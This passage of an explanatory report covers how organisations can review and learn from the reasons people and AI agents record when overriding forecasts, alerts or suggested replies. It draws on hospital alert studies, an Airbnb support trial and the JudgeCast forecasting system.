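The planner's number was closer to the total of 644, missing by 6 units while the agent's missed by 44. The regional figures are the evidence about the planner's reason. If the 44 extra sales had been spread evenly across the country, the advertisement would have been an unlikely cause, and the planner would have been right by luck or for some other reason. The reviewer could tell these cases apart only because the planner wrote down in advance where the extra sales should appear.

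One case can still be misleading, because a competitor in the north might have run out of stock that week. If later promotions show the same pattern, the planner should change the instruction, for example so that the agent adds 50 units only when a promotion includes television advertising and otherwise uses the software's forecast unchanged.

### Reading 200 reasons a day

If an organisation records 200 reasons a day and each takes two minutes to review, reviewing them all takes about 6.7 hours a day, which is nearly a full-time job. Two minutes is hardly enough time to open the evidence, let alone phone a customer.

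Suppose 10 of the 200 entries have a serious problem and the reviewer has time for 40. The table assumes that the reviewer recognises every problem in the entries they read, that four of the 10 are among the 40 highest-stakes entries, and that software finds seven of the 10 when it selects 40 entries and six when it selects 30.

| Method | Entries read | Time | Problems found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read everything | 200 | 6.7 hours | 10 |
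| Highest stakes | 40 | 1.3 hours | 4 |
| Random sample | 40 | 1.3 hours | 2 on average |
| Software's selection | 40 | 1.3 hours | 7 |
| Software's selection plus 10 random entries | 40 | 1.3 hours | About 6 |

A threshold should depend more on the stakes than on the size of the change. At the companies Fildes and Goodwin studied, a reviewer who read only the largest adjustments would spend much of the time on good decisions. It would be better to review upward changes there and, for AI agents, actions that are hard to undo. Whoever makes the changes may also learn where the threshold is. A planner who wants to add 80 units without attracting attention could add 40 twice, unless the software combines changes to the same forecast.

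Random sampling finds few problems on any one day, but no author can avoid it. If reviewers sample 40 of 200 entries each day, and someone writes one dishonest reason a day, the chance that a reviewer reads at least one of them within 10 working days is 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The sample should include AI deviations that a person accepted without comment, because otherwise accepting a deviation is always less work than reversing it.

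How well automated selection works depends on the signal it uses. Aaron and colleagues compared ways to find faulty hospital alert rules using the comments doctors wrote when overriding the alerts. Of the 120 rules they investigated, 75 were faulty or needed improvement, so a random sample of 20 would include about 12 such rules.

| How the researchers ranked the rules | Faulty or improvable rules in the top 20 |
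|---|---|
| How often doctors commented | 8 |
| Random order (expected) | About 12 |
| Share of comments with angry words or punctuation | 16 |
| Share of comments that a trained classifier flagged | 17 |

Ranking alerts by the number of comments did worse than chance, while a simple list of angry words did almost as well as the classifier. An angry comment such as "He is on beta blocker!" often contains the fact the alert missed. But this method finds faulty alerts, not dishonest doctors, since someone writing a false reason would probably stay calm.

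The hospital group decided to have its staff read every comment each day, with the angry ones highlighted. This was feasible because the rules in the study had received about 55 comments a day, averaging 25 characters. Most organisations with longer reasons will need to read a mixture of entries flagged by software and entries chosen at random. In the worked example, reading the 10 random entries uncovers only about one extra problem every four days, but it shows how many problems the software misses. Without them, nobody would notice if the software failed to recognise a new kind of false reason.

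### Learning from the reasons

The most direct way to learn from a reason is to fix the fault it identifies. At Aaron and colleagues' hospitals, doctors reported that a low-potassium alert was appearing for patients with normal levels. The alert fired whenever the potassium field contained text, such as "hemolyzed" for a damaged blood sample. After the repair, it appeared 474 times a week, down from 977. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* sorted doctors' comments by the part of the alert's design they criticised, such as the information it gave or the person who received it. Sorting reasons this way gives whoever maintains a model or an instruction a list of things to change.

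An organisation can also train a model on the log. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial at Airbnb in which 40 customer support staff handled more than 5,000 cases. The staff recorded whether they used the AI's suggested reply and why, so the log covered acceptances as well as rejections. They also compared two suggested replies, rated the documents the AI had used and listed any it had missed. After retraining, the system found 70.8% of the relevant documents, up from 63.4%, and staff adopted its suggestions 4.5% more often. Reasons were only one of four kinds of feedback, so their share of the improvement is unknown.

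Recording the decision and the reason took a median of 0.95 minutes but an average of 3.7, because a few entries took far longer. The average is the safer basis for planning staff time, although it may include interruptions. At the average rate, writing 200 entries would take more than 12 hours, nearly twice as long as reviewing them at two minutes each.

In a separate comparison of about 2,000 cases, reviewers found that staff judged the suggested replies about as reliably after a conversation as during it. Staff were worse at listing missing information afterwards, with agreement with reviewers at 76.5% during the conversation and 63.9% after it. An override form could therefore ask for the missing fact immediately and a longer explanation later, unless someone needs the reason to detect bad faith.

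Some of the reasons Airbnb staff gave contradicted what they did. For example, someone might reject a reply because of its formatting and then use the same formatting. Zhao and colleagues had a language model look for such contradictions and other poor entries. It removed 14.3% of the training examples for the search models and 34.5% of those for the model that writes replies. The search models found 70.8% of relevant documents with this filter and 67.0% without it, but the filter did not make the replies significantly more helpful or correct.

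A filter like this can't catch a false reason that fits its author's actions. If a planner repeatedly cuts forecasts to earn a bonus but writes that customers are reducing stock, a model trained on those entries may learn to cut forecasts whenever a customer mentions stock. A model trained on the mostly empty reasons that Alsaidan and colleagues found in Riyadh could learn little except that doctors usually override alerts.

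Checking reasons against outcomes before training helps but isn't always enough. JudgeCast's forecasts improved on some datasets and got worse on others when it stored its past decisions without filtering them. When it kept only decisions that had beaten the base forecast, squared error on the retail sales task was still about 60% higher than with no memory.

JudgeCast got better results by revising its judgments with hindsight. After each outcome, the language model was given the base forecast's error and wrote four alternative sets of judgments. The system calculated the correction that each alternative and the original set would have produced, then stored the best set if its corrected forecast beat the base forecast. This lowered squared error by an average of 12.1% compared with having no memory.

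In the five electricity markets, the system found a set of judgments that beat the base forecast in 85% to 94% of cases. A reason that fits is evidently easy to find once the outcome is known, and *JudgeCast* cautions that a set of judgments can beat the base forecast without describing the real causes. A company that learns this way should store the revised judgments in a separate memory and leave the original reasons unchanged. If it overwrote them, the log would contain what the author should have thought, and a reviewer could no longer tell whether the author had acted in good faith.
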